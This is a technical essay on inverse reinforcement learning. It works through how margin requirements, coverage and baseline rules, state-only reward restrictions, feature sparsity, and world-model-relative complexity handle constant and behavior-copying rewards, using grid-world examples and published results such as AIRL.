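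*RevengeBench* (2026) counts length explicitly, but for policies rather than rewards. In one of its baselines, a language model writes five programs that might explain a player's behavior in a game. The baseline scores them mainly by how well they fit that behavior, with a weak preference for shorter programs, so length matters only between programs that fit about equally well.

GRACE's mistakes resemble both of the degenerate rewards. In a BabyAI task that requires opening two doors in order, it often produced a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent has to move two balls into each other's rooms, some of its rewards rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping the balls anywhere. These rewards are too broad, and the constant reward is the extreme case. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant failed trajectory easily corrects such errors, but that GRACE can still infer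 the expert's intent incorrectly from demonstrations alone.

In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, the generated program made the opposite error and rewarded the robot for resembling the expert. It includes bonuses for negative values of two of the robot's state variables. The code comments give the reason as "expert states are typically negative". Training on this reward still produced a good hopper, with an average score of 2,143, compared with 2,212 for the true reward.

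## Requiring a margin

Long before anyone scored tasks by description length, Ng and Russell addressed the constant reward differently, by having the learner favor rewards under which the demonstrated behavior beats its alternatives by a margin. If someone walks straight to a corner, a reward that makes every other walk just as good doesn't explain why they took that one.

### Margins over actions, policies and paths

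The margin in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* compares actions. In each state, the gap is the Q value of the demonstrated action minus that of the best other action. As Komanduru and Honorio set out the method, the learner adds up the gaps and subtracts a penalty for size. Up to a constant factor, it maximizes

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a)] − λ · Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over the states and the maximum runs over the actions other than π(s). No gap may be negative, and no reward may exceed a fixed bound R_max in absolute value. Without the bound, doubling the reward would double every gap, and there would be no best answer. The Gradient calls the gap and the penalty heuristics, and reports that Ng and Russell thought other heuristics might be useful too.

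In the two-room world, the demonstrator always goes to B. With γ = 0.9, the gap in each room is 0.9 · (R(B) − R(A)). If R_max is 1 and λ is below 1.8, the best reward is 1 in B and −1 in A. If λ is above 1.8, the penalty on any nonzero reward is larger than the sum of its gaps, so the best reward is zero in both rooms.

Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies instead. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), so a policy's value is w · μ, where μ is the policy's discounted total of each feature. The algorithm starts with a random policy. At each step, it finds the weights, with length at most 1, that put the expert ahead of every policy found so far by the largest margin t. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the set. The margin shrinks as the algorithm succeeds, and the algorithm stops when t falls below a small tolerance. At that point, under any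 permitted weights, at least one policy in the set does nearly as well as the expert. The method can therefore guarantee good performance without guaranteeing that it finds the right reward.

A third version, from Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, demands a bigger margin over worse alternatives. A loss L(y) measures how far a path y strays from the teacher's path, for instance by counting the cells on it that the teacher did not visit. The teacher's path must beat y by at least L(y), but the learner can buy exceptions, called slack. For a single demonstration, it minimizes

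½‖w‖² + C · ζ, subject to: return of the teacher's path + ζ ≥ return of y + L(y) for every path y.

Here ζ is the slack and C sets how heavily it is penalized. Slack is useful because teachers are imperfect and features are crude, so there may be no weights that meet every margin in full.

### The constant goes and the copy stays

A constant reward makes all these margins zero, so requiring any positive margin excludes it. If the size of the reward is capped, a large enough required margin also excludes nearly constant rewards. With slack, a constant reward is allowed, but the learner incurs a penalty for every margin the reward fails to provide.

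On the 8×8 grid with γ = 0.9, the copying reward R_π passes easily, with a gap of 1 in every cell. The goal reward does far worse. Its gap is 0 in the 49 cells where right and down both lie on a shortest route. In the top right corner, seven steps from the goal, the best move is worth 0.9⁶ and bumping into a wall is worth 0.9⁷, so the gap is about 0.053. One step from the goal, the gap is still only 0.1. Over the 63 non-goal cells, the gaps add up to 1.04 for the goal reward and 63 for the copying reward.

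A learner that requires a positive gap in every state will therefore reject the intended reward and keep the behavior-copying one. Scaling up the goal reward doesn't help, since a gap of 0 stays 0 at any scale.

Nor can a better choice of threshold fix this. Suppose that rewards may be any numbers from 0 to 1 and may depend on the action, and that every state offers at least two actions. Then no reward has a gap above 1 in every state:

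1. Take the state s with the lowest value, V_min. Any other action there earns at least 0 now and leads to a state worth at least V_min, so its Q value is at least γV_min.
2. The gap in s is therefore at most V_min − γV_min = (1 − γ)V_min.
3. No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this gap is at most 1.

The copying reward R_π is the only reward that reaches that limit in every state. A gap of 1 in s requires V_min = 1/(1 − γ), so every demonstrated action must earn 1. The other actions must then earn 0 to leave a gap of 1. So any threshold that excludes R_π also excludes every other reward.

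### Adding up the gaps

Ng and Russell maximize the sum of the gaps rather than the smallest gap, and the sum can favor a reward other than R_π. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so R_π maximizes the gap in every state, and therefore the sum, by giving 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to all others.

With a longer horizon, a wrong action can also reduce the agent's return by taking it somewhere worse. In the two-room world, suppose the reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. At γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B, which sums to 2.8. The copying reward also rewards the move from A to B, so being in A is less of a disadvantage, and the gaps sum to 2. The summed margin is therefore larger here when the agent is rewarded for being in the right place than when it is rewarded for making the right moves.

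On the grid, by contrast, if the demonstrated policy is "right until the wall, then down", no reward between 0 and 1 gives a larger total gap than the copying reward, whatever the discount factor. In each of the first seven columns, the cells can be paired vertically, with the walker swapping between the two cells of a pair. In the last column, the walker can push against the right-hand wall and stay put. The policy rejects all 63 of these moves, and together they land once in each of the 63 cells. The gap in a cell is at most its value minus γ times the value of the cell where its rejected move lands. Adding these bounds shows that the total gap is at most (1 − γ) times the sum of all the values. This product is at most 63, which the copying reward achieves.

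None of this applies directly to Ng and Russell's method, because their rewards depend only on the state. Such a reward can't reward pressing "right" in a cell without also rewarding pressing "down" there. For the demonstrator who stays in whichever room they start in, no reward that depends only on the room gives the behavior a margin, but R_π, which also depends on the action, gives it a gap of 1 in both rooms. Part of the protection in the original method therefore comes from the restriction on rewards and not from the margin.

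### Margins over whole paths

Comparing whole policies doesn't avoid the problem. In the first round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the list contains one random policy, and the best weights point along μ_E − μ₀, the expert's feature totals minus the random policy's. Abbeel and Ng note that the features may depend on actions as well as states. If there is one feature for every state-action pair, the resulting reward is a weighted version of the copying reward with added penalties. It rewards the expert's moves in proportion to how often and how early the expert made them, and penalizes moves that the random policy made more.

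On the grid, Ratliff and colleagues' objective, which is minimized, also favors the copying reward if the features can express it. Suppose the teacher walks along the top and right edges in 14 moves, with no discounting. The walk along the left and bottom edges visits 13 cells that the teacher didn't, so the teacher's walk should score at least 13 more. A goal reward of 1 gives both walks the same score and needs 13 units of slack, so the objective is 0.5 + 13C. A reward of 1 for each of the teacher's 14 moves needs no slack, because each cell off the teacher's path takes at least one unrewarded move to reach. The objective is then 14 × ½ = 7. At C = 1, the goal reward's value is 13.5, almost twice as high. Lowering C doesn't change which reward is favored, because both rewards can then be scaled down, and the scaled copying reward still has the lower value.

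With only a feature for reaching the goal, the learner can't distinguish the two routes, so it incurs the 13-unit penalty and keeps the goal reward. Slack preserves the intended reward here only because the features allow no better alternative.

A designer could also change the loss. Ratliff and colleagues found that their planner did somewhat better when they smoothed the loss so that paths near the teacher's were also acceptable. A designer could go further and set the loss to zero for every shortest route. The goal reward, if large enough, would then need no slack. But the designer would have to know in advance which departures are harmless, which is much of what the learner is supposed to find out. The copying reward would still satisfy all the margins, so the designer would need another criterion to choose between the two rewards.

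They describe the goal as mimicking the teacher's behavior and make no claim about a true reward behind it, so a copy would not have been a failure for their purposes. But they needed the imitation to carry over to new places. In one experiment, they gave the learner a single example path on a satellite image and had it plan in a different part of the map. It followed roads when the example had kept to the road, and hid among the trees when the example had done that. The features were color classes from the image, smoothed to capture what was nearby, so the learned costs could depend on roads and trees but not on the teacher's particular moves.

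### Margins as insurance

Another reason to require a margin, unrelated to degenerate rewards, is estimation error. Komanduru and Honorio consider a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. If the demonstrated policy is only tied for best under the inferred reward, a tiny error in the estimates can make it suboptimal. They define the margin as the smallest gap after the reward is scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1. The number of samples that guarantees a correct answer grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the data required, and with no margin no finite amount is enough.

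This argument is sound for a learner that is unsure of its world model. Here the world model is known, so the margin isn't needed to protect against errors in it. Requiring a margin also rules out ties, which on the grid are part of what the designer intends.

### Fines for unobserved actions

Kim and colleagues give the most recent version of the reply in their May 2026 paper on learning without an optimal demonstrator. They assume that each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by at most a known amount, and they keep every reward consistent with those limits. Their fixed total of 1 still allows a constant reward, so they add further rules.

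One rule is a coverage penalty. For every pair of state and action that no demonstrator was seen using, the chosen reward must make the action at least δ worse than the state's value. They prove that any policy then loses at least δ times the share of its time spent on unobserved pairs, minus the smallest of the demonstrators' allowed shortfalls. The rule moves the choice from the boundary of the set of fitting rewards into its interior. They relate it to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), which represents the whole set by its center.

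With a single walk, the penalty does push toward copying. Suppose the walker is known to be optimal and starts by going right. The walk doesn't include the move down from that corner, so that move must be worse by at least δ. Under the goal reward the two moves are equally good, so the goal reward fails for any positive δ. The listed copy, which divides the total evenly among the 14 demonstrated moves and staying at the goal, gives 1/15 to each and passes for any δ up to 1/15. The intended reward is on the boundary because of its ties, so preferring the interior leads away from it.

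Varied demonstrations reverse the result. If the walks together show every move that lies on a shortest route, the penalty applies only to moves that waste time. A reward for being at the goal then passes for any δ up to 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. A reward that copies all the demonstrated moves has to divide the total among 112 moves and the stay at the goal, so it passes only for δ up to 1/113. Covering every such move takes at least 14 walks, because the seventh move alone has 14 possibilities and each walk shows one of them, so a commuter who always takes the same route never provides this evidence.

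### Comparison with a bad policy

Kim and colleagues' other main rule is to choose, from the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one under which the demonstrators outperform a weak baseline policy by the most on average. If no natural baseline is available, they suggest a policy that acts at random.

This rule does better on the grid, even with one walk. At γ = 0.9, a walker who reaches the goal after 14 moves and stays there spends about 23 percent of its discounted time at the goal, and a random walker spends almost none. If all the reward is for staying at the goal, the difference between them is about 0.23. The listed copy gives the demonstrator 1/15 per step, so its difference can't exceed 0.067. The rule therefore selects the goal reward. The existence of equally good routes doesn't change this, because the rule compares the walk only with a bad policy and not with every alternative.

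But much of this success is due to the fixed total, which means that a reward spread over many different moves gives little for each. The discount factor matters too. At γ = 0.8, the goal is so distant that its reward gives a difference of only 0.044, while the listed copy gives more than 0.05. For large problems, Kim and colleagues drop the fixed total and let each reward lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On the grid, the rule then assigns 1 to every pair that the demonstrator uses more than the baseline does and 0 to the rest, which is exactly the listed copy.

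The test of the baseline rule used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew certain portals and otherwise took the ordinary shortest route. In one series, each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all and was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The score is the difference between the best possible return under the inferred reward and the return the truly optimal policy gets under that same reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

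| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Baseline rule | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Baseline rule | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more impressive because the method combined 20 poor demonstrators into a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal, while maximum entropy barely improved. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, as would a reward that copied the optimal policy. The baseline rule excludes the constant reward by design, but we can't tell from the scores whether the method found a reward for reaching the goal or one that only copies good moves.

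The experiment with language models and arithmetic tools depended on a well-chosen baseline. A demonstrator that didn't know the right tool wrote "unknown" instead, so with all five demonstrators, "unknown" outnumbered the right name four to one. The baseline answer had "unknown" in place of every tool. Subtracting the baseline leaves a positive score for the right name and a negative one for "unknown". With this rule, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with five. A baseline that made different mistakes would not have canceled the demonstrators' errors as well.

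Kim and colleagues also consider adding comparisons between demonstrators. If one is known to outperform another by some amount, the reward must reflect at least that difference, which excludes the constant reward without needing a baseline. Like every margin, though, this only sets a minimum difference between better and worse behavior. It doesn't correct the copying reward on the grid, which assigns different values to two routes that the designer considers equally good. To correct that, the learner would need information that some departures from the demonstration are no worse than following it.

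## Restricting what the reward may depend on

The copying reward does well on margins because it can reward an action directly. A designer can prevent this by letting the reward depend only on the state, or only on a few chosen features. No candidate can then simply reward "the action the demonstrator took". The intended reward needs only a small change, so that the agent is rewarded for being at the goal instead of for arriving there.

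### Two states with the same choices

Suppose that states s₁ and s₂ offer the same two moves, one to x and one to y. The demonstrator goes to x from s₁ and to y from s₂. Under a state-only reward, the two options at s₁ are worth

R(s₁) + γV(x) and R(s₁) + γV(y).

R(s₁) appears in both, so going to x is optimal only if V(x) ≥ V(y). The choice at s₂ requires V(y) ≥ V(x). A state-only reward can therefore fit this behavior only if V(x) = V(y). Such a reward explains the behavior in sense (a), but no state-only reward explains it in sense (b).

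The restriction thus makes the learner's hypothesis testable. If ten states each offered a choice between x and y, there would be 1,024 deterministic policies. A copying reward could make any of them uniquely optimal, but a state-only reward could do so for only two, "always x" and "always y".

The same conflict can arise on the grid. Suppose a walker circles clockwise around a block of four cells. From the upper left cell they step to the upper right one, although the lower left is just as close. From the lower right cell they step to the lower left one, although the upper right is just as close. Under a state-only reward, these two destinations must be equally good, so the reward can't explain why the walker never goes counterclockwise.

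For a maximum entropy demonstrator, the test is quantitative. Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward fits a complete policy if and only if some function v of the state satisfies

λ · [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ · Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] · v(s′)

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. In words, the log-odds of two actions must match the difference in value between the places they lead to. A demonstrator who goes to x 73 percent of the time from s₁ must also do so 73 percent of the time from s₂. On the 8×8 grid, the condition gives 192 equations, leaving out those that compare a₀ with itself, and only 64 unknowns. Most policies fail it.

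### How copying returns

The grid walk passes the test easily. When moves are deterministic, a state-only reward can make the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal whenever the states can be ranked so that, from each state, the demonstrator's next state is above every other state reachable in one move. One such reward is R(s) = V(s) − γ max V(s′), where V gives higher-ranked states higher values and the maximum is over the states s′ reachable from s in one move.

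We can number the cells of the 14-move walk from 1 to 15, use those numbers as values, and give every other cell a value of 0. On a shortest walk, each cell touches only the walk cells just before and after it, so the next cell always has the highest value the walker can reach in one move. With γ = 0.9 and a goal that the walker never leaves, the reward rises from −0.8 in the starting corner to 0.5 just before the goal, and it is 1.5 at the goal. This reward leads the walker along the demonstrated route, even though it depends only on the cell and not on the action. A flat reward of 1 for every visited cell is simpler but allows ties, because moving back and forth between visited cells earns as much as following the route to the goal.

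Behavior that fits no ranking can be copied if the state also records the previous state and action, because "x, reached from s₁" and "x, reached from s₂" are then different states and can have different rewards. The learner can then use R_π itself, delivered one step late, though the delay shrinks its margin from 1 to γ.

If the reward can also depend on time, it can copy any single walk in a world without chance by rewarding the walker for being in the right cell at the right moment. This can keep the clockwise walker circling. Adding a clock does not help when the demonstrator may start in either s₁ or s₂, because both starts lead to x or y at the same time, but letting the reward depend on the whole history does. A detailed description of the physical world contains much of this history anyway, in tire tracks, camera footage and people's memories, so limiting the reward to states restricts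 it very little unless the designer also keeps the states coarse.

How much a feature restriction rules out similarly depends on the features. With a single feature for being at the goal, the learner can conclude only that the walker seeks the goal, avoids it or doesn't care. With one feature for each of the 64 cells, it can express the trail, and with one for each of the 256 pairs of cell and move, it can express R_π. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but in its experiments each state and action gets its own indicator, so the assumption rules out very little there.

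Restricting what the reward may depend on cannot exclude the constant reward, because a constant depends on nothing. The restriction may even make the constant reward more likely to be chosen, because excluding the copying rewards can leave fewer alternatives, as happened with the demonstrator who stayed in whichever room they started in.

### When watching is enough

If a state-only reward does fit, the learner may be able to recover it without preferring simpler rewards. With unrestricted rewards, the policy on the grid leaves one number undetermined for each of the 64 cells. Cao and colleagues proved that the state-only restriction leaves only a constant shared by all the cells undetermined, provided that the demonstrator's actions have sufficiently varied effects. The exact condition is that constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action.

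When transitions are deterministic, this condition is simpler. Call two states linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The policy determines the state-only reward up to a constant if and only if every two states are linked.

It fails, for example, if the 8×8 grid has no walls and a walker who leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. If we color the cells like a chessboard, every move changes color. At γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of each white cell and subtracting 1 from each black cell has no effect on behavior, because no choice of moves can change the sequence of colors. So the learner can't tell whether the walker's reward includes this pattern. With walls, bumping into one leaves the walker on the same color, which links the two colors and makes the pattern detectable.

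*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the idea of linked states and stated that linking all the states was sufficient. Cao and colleagues showed that on some readings of this condition it isn't. In a world with random outcomes and a single action, all states may be linked, but the agent has no choices, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward. For random outcomes, they also require each state to have at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

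These results assume that the demonstrator is a maximum entropy agent with a known λ and that the learner knows its action probabilities in every state. A single walk provides far less information. If no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to find a reward that depends on actions as little as possible.

### Few changes and few features

A learner can prefer rewards that need few features instead of choosing the features beforehand. Shehab and colleagues studied this preference and a preference for rewards that rarely change. They assume a known world, a fixed deadline and a maximum entropy demonstrator whose reward may differ from step to step.

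For rewards that change rarely, a greedy method provably finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. It works backward from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward fits, then starting a new one. In a test on a 5×5 grid over 50 steps, with rewards that changed five times, the method found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only 1.1 on average, so limited data led to an explanation that was too simple even on this small grid.

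The method looks for a small set of features by writing the reward at each step as one column of a matrix. The number of features needed is the matrix's rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Finding the lowest rank is hard in general, so the method minimizes a standard substitute, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which doesn't guarantee the fewest features. In the test, the agent's reward depended on a home cell and a water cell, with weights that drifted over time, and the method recovered both features.

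They then changed the grid by adding either barriers or "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of the expert's new behavior, so higher is better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL, state-only | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy, state-only | −1.324 | −1.328 |
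| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

On the grid with barriers, both state-only rewards predicted the expert worse than the old policy did, so restricting a reward to states does not guarantee that it transfers. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the dynamic method learned from far fewer demonstrations and the maximum entropy method assumed an unchanging reward, although it received the true features.

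Another problem with counting features is that it doesn't limit what a feature may contain. "Does what the demonstrator would do" is a single feature. If the policy is the same at every step, log π is the same column repeated, so its rank is 1. Copying needs more features only when the policy changes over time, as it did in this experiment.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran the best-known test of state-only rewards. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a network to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, as GAIL does, but gives the network's score a particular form:

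f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward to keep, and the h terms are meant to absorb differences in value between states. A version that learns one unrestricted score for each state and action ends up with log π, the maximum entropy form of the copying reward. Fu and colleagues observed that this reward sometimes only encouraged mimicry after the environment changed. They therefore made g depend only on the state, and proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if each action's outcome is certain, the states are linked, and the true reward also depends only on the state.

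In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go around on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. For each reward, they trained a new policy in the changed environment and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Method | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
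|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward worked nearly as well as the true reward, while the point trained on the state-action reward kept heading toward the blocked path. The ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but it scored only 41 percent as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

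GAN-GCL, an earlier method that judges whole trajectories, gained almost nothing from the restriction because it had learned poor rewards even for the original tasks. The restriction can also hurt performance when the reward isn't transferred to a new setting. In that case, on the running task Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

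*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the same transfer environments with a different training algorithm and also found that the learned reward helped after the change. In an Arctic shipping comparison in *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), agents trained from scratch on the state-only reward from standard AIRL reached new destinations about 81 percent of the time. The figure was 59 percent for a variant with a nonlinear reward and 9 percent for random actions.

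Other studies found that AIRL transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the training algorithm, not the state-only design. They recommend learning the reward with a method that uses only data from the current policy, then training the new policy with a method that reuses older data. They also replace the linking condition with the requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. A related paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes cases where AIRL does not recover the reward because they meet Fu and colleagues' condition but not the rank condition.

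The rank condition is not sufficient either. In a world where every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random, P − I has the required rank, yet every state-only reward produces the same random behavior. P averages over the expert's actions, but a learner has to know how the actions differ in their effects. Cao and colleagues' condition compares actions, so it rules this case out.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* lists the assumptions behind AIRL's guarantee. Both the true and the learned reward must be state-only, outcomes must be certain, the states must be suitably linked, and training must reach an exact optimum. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely have certain outcomes or state-only rewards, because people's gains usually depend on their actions. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses state-action rewards because the state-only form needs the actual next state,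 which is often missing from recorded or partial data.

### Who chooses the features

A critic can object that the designer has supplied the answer by choosing the features. On the 8×8 grid, learning is almost trivial if the only feature is being at the bottom right corner. But the designer has then supplied the 6 bits needed to pick that cell out of 64, which is exactly what the intended reward needs to specify its goal. The demonstration adds only that the walker seeks the corner.

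If the designer chooses the wrong restriction, the candidates may not include the intended reward. The stairs and the elevator, for example, lead to the same floor. If the state records only the floor, a state-only learner has to treat someone who climbs the stairs every day for exercise as indifferent between the two.

The learner may also reach a confident but wrong conclusion. Suppose a demonstrator goes to x 80 percent of the time from s₁ and 20 percent from s₂, and 90 percent of the observations come from s₁. The best-fitting state-only reward predicts x 74 percent of the time from both states. A machine trained to maximize this reward would go to x from s₂, although the demonstrator usually does not.

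Cao and colleagues' equations would reveal this misfit, given enough data from both states. That is an advantage over the copying reward, which fits any policy and so can't fail such a test. But a failed test does not show which assumption is wrong. There may be too few features, or the demonstrator may have a habit that the fixed planner can't represent.

The best reply to the critic is that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. Without a restriction, no number of demonstrations in that one environment can settle the 64 free numbers on the grid, so something else has to. A designer who doesn't choose features still chooses what counts as a state, and a learner that prefers short programs still depends on the choice of programming language.

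These choices differ, though, in how much information about the goal they give the learner. "Depends only on the state" is a short rule that can apply to every task and doesn't mention a goal. A feature for each cell is equally neutral. If a designer fixes the features once and the learner then recovers a hundred different goals, the information about those goals must have come from the demonstrations. If the designer chooses a feature after looking at the task, the learner deserves much less credit for recovering the goal.

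Demonstrations in other environments can partly replace restrictions on what the reward may depend on, since two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the environment.

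*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured how much varying the environment helps, using 100 demonstrations in small random worlds. A reward learned in one environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 new environments, slightly worse than a cloned policy's 0.15. Spreading the demonstrations evenly over ten varied environments cut the loss to 0.03. This approach still assumes the expert keeps the same reward everywhere and the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

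In the same paper's maze experiments, the learner chose which mazes to watch the expert in, and it often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. When these mazes were otherwise open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the cells it could reach were all equally rewarding. Under a reward that marks a trail through those cells, the expert would have followed the trail.

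## Measuring complexity relative to a world model

A learner that already has useful concepts may not need a designer to choose features for it. An experienced driver can learn "stop where the passenger is waiting" from one or two demonstrations because they already know what a passenger is. A learner that had to build "passenger" out of raw positions and velocities might need thousands of lines of code, and a reward that copies the driver's movements could look simple by comparison. A defender of simplicity can therefore reply that the learner should measure only the complexity a reward adds to its world model, K(R | M), rather than K(R).

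### What a pointer saves

If the world model M contains about a million concepts, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits. A reward that combines "passenger", "waiting" and "stopped beside" then takes about 60 bits plus some code to join them, however long the three definitions are. It is reasonable not to count the length of M, because the learner needs M anyway to predict what will happen, and every candidate reward can use it, so its length cancels when rewards are compared. A program that states M in full and then describes R in terms of M is a complete description of R, so K(R) can exceed K(R | M) by at most the length of M plus a small constant.

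An intended reward with a shorter description needs fewer demonstrations to beat the zero reward. On the 8×8 grid, each new walk takes 16.3 fewer bits to record under the goal reward than under the zero reward. If defining the goal took 1,000 bits, the goal reward would give the shorter two-part code from the 62nd walk on. If a 30-bit pointer were enough, it would do so from the second walk on.

The reply is weaker against the copying reward. The bound K(R_π | p, M) ≤ K(R* | p, M) + c is already conditioned on the program M, so it holds whatever concepts M contains. If R* shrinks to 60 bits, the copying reward takes at most 60 + c bits. The constant c may also shrink, because a learner with a library of human concepts probably has "imitate" among them, and a 20-bit pointer to that concept could replace much of the 136 bits of Python in the earlier example.

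### Three world models

Which reward gains more depends on what M contains. The comparison below is based on the definitions, not on a published result, and it keeps the planner fixed.

The first M to consider contains only the grid's physics, meaning where each move leads. If obstacles block some of the 62 cells other than the start and the goal, in no particular pattern, stating the layout takes up to 62 bits. The intended reward doesn't depend on the obstacles and takes 6 bits to pick out the goal, with or without M. The copying reward must specify moves that avoid the obstacles. Without M, its program must contain either the layout or the moves that the layout requires, but with M it can compute those moves. Including the physics in M therefore shortens the copying reward by up to 62 bits and doesn't shorten the intended reward.

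Adding useful concepts to M can shorten both rewards. A mark on the goal cell, for example, shortens each by 6 bits, because the copying program can contain the intended reward. Concepts help R* more when it includes details that no choice reveals, and this is the reply's best case. In the example with 64 prize rooms, the copying reward was shorter because it left out a 640-bit list of the prizes' values. If M already stores a price for each prize, and the designer values the prizes at those prices, R* can refer to those prices and avoid nearly all of the 640 bits. The copying reward never contained the list, so its length doesn't change.

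Finally, if M includes a model of the walker that predicts each move, "whatever this person would do" is also a short pointer. Choosing one person out of a million takes 20 bits, plus code to read off the predicted move, and the pointer's length doesn't depend on how many odd habits the walker has. A complete physical simulation would allow a similar pointer even without the concept of a person, since it includes the walker's brain. Specifying one cubic meter within 10 kilometers above the Earth's surface, at one second of a given century, takes about 94 bits. The program would also need code to follow the body at that location and recognize its actions.

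| What M supplies | Saving for the intended reward | Saving for the copying reward |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, such as the layout of obstacles | None | Up to 62 bits |
| A concept that affects no choice, such as prize prices | Nearly 640 bits | None |
| A model of the demonstrator | None, unless M marks what the demonstrator wants | The remaining description of the policy, minus the pointer |

The zero reward has almost nothing to save, and it is still the shortest of the three in every row.

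If the world model also includes the demonstrator, varied demonstrations no longer stop the copying reward from becoming the simpler explanation. A list of moves grows with each new route, but a pointer to the walker stays the same length because the state now includes whatever in the walker's head decides between right and down. Suppose the pointer and its code take 156 bits. The goal reward takes 6 bits plus 11.7 for each walk, so its total passes 156 on the thirteenth walk, even if all thirteen walks are different. But if the walker chooses at random, the model can't predict the route, and the copying reward never becomes the simpler explanation.

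### Goals that carry over to larger worlds

A single grid is a weak test of a pointer, because a goal should also make sense on other grids. For example, a short procedure can find a maze's exit in the environment's data and assign a reward of 1 there and a small negative reward everywhere else. The same procedure works in a maze of any size, whereas a table of moves grows with the number of cells. This suggests treating a goal as a description of behavior that, given data about the environment, stays short as the environment grows.

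Copies that list the demonstrator's moves fail this test, but other copies pass. One runs the planner on the intended reward in each new maze and rewards the moves the planner returns. This copy is fairly harmless, because recomputing the moves leads the agent to the exit every time. A pointer to the demonstrator also has a constant length, but it repeats the demonstrator's mistakes in every maze. "Always go right" is shorter than any of these, but few people would call it a goal, because an agent following it does nothing to make sure it can keep going right.

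### Finding what a person wants

The exception in the table's last row matters most for a learner that models people. If M marked the part of its model that represents what the walker wants, "satisfy that" would be about as short as "do what the walker would do".

People seem able to identify one another's preferences. Armstrong imagines a "Human Agency Interpreter" in the brain, which people use to work out what others believe and want, partly through empathy. Splitting someone's behavior into preferences and mistakes is simple given such a theory of mind but complex without it. The split feels simple to us because we can't switch our own interpreter off.

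A learner would therefore need to find the interpreter first. Armstrong hopes that a few examples and the Wikipedia page on theory of mind would be enough, but the interpreter may be so entangled with the rest of the brain that nobody can isolate it without already having one. He points out that the brain reuses its parts. For example, a moral preference for purity relies on the same parts as disgust. He also argues that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number sways a person's judgment, is formally very close to a matter of taste. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories themselves are poorly separated.

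Armstrong argues in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* that this ability depends on how humans happened to evolve and does not follow from logic alone. He expects that humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives no matter how much information they had. If he is right, a learner won't acquire the interpreter just by reasoning better, but it might by modeling humans.

A full model of the brain would not determine which planner and reward are correct either. Armstrong already assumes that the observer knows the brain's internal wiring when he argues that many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behavior.

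Even labeling the parts of a known program is ambiguous. Suppose someone wants to divide a robot's code into beliefs, preferences and an action selector. They could treat the first two as wires that only pass signals along, and count everything else as the selector. That division is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying where the real modules begin and end. To exclude it, someone has to add assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

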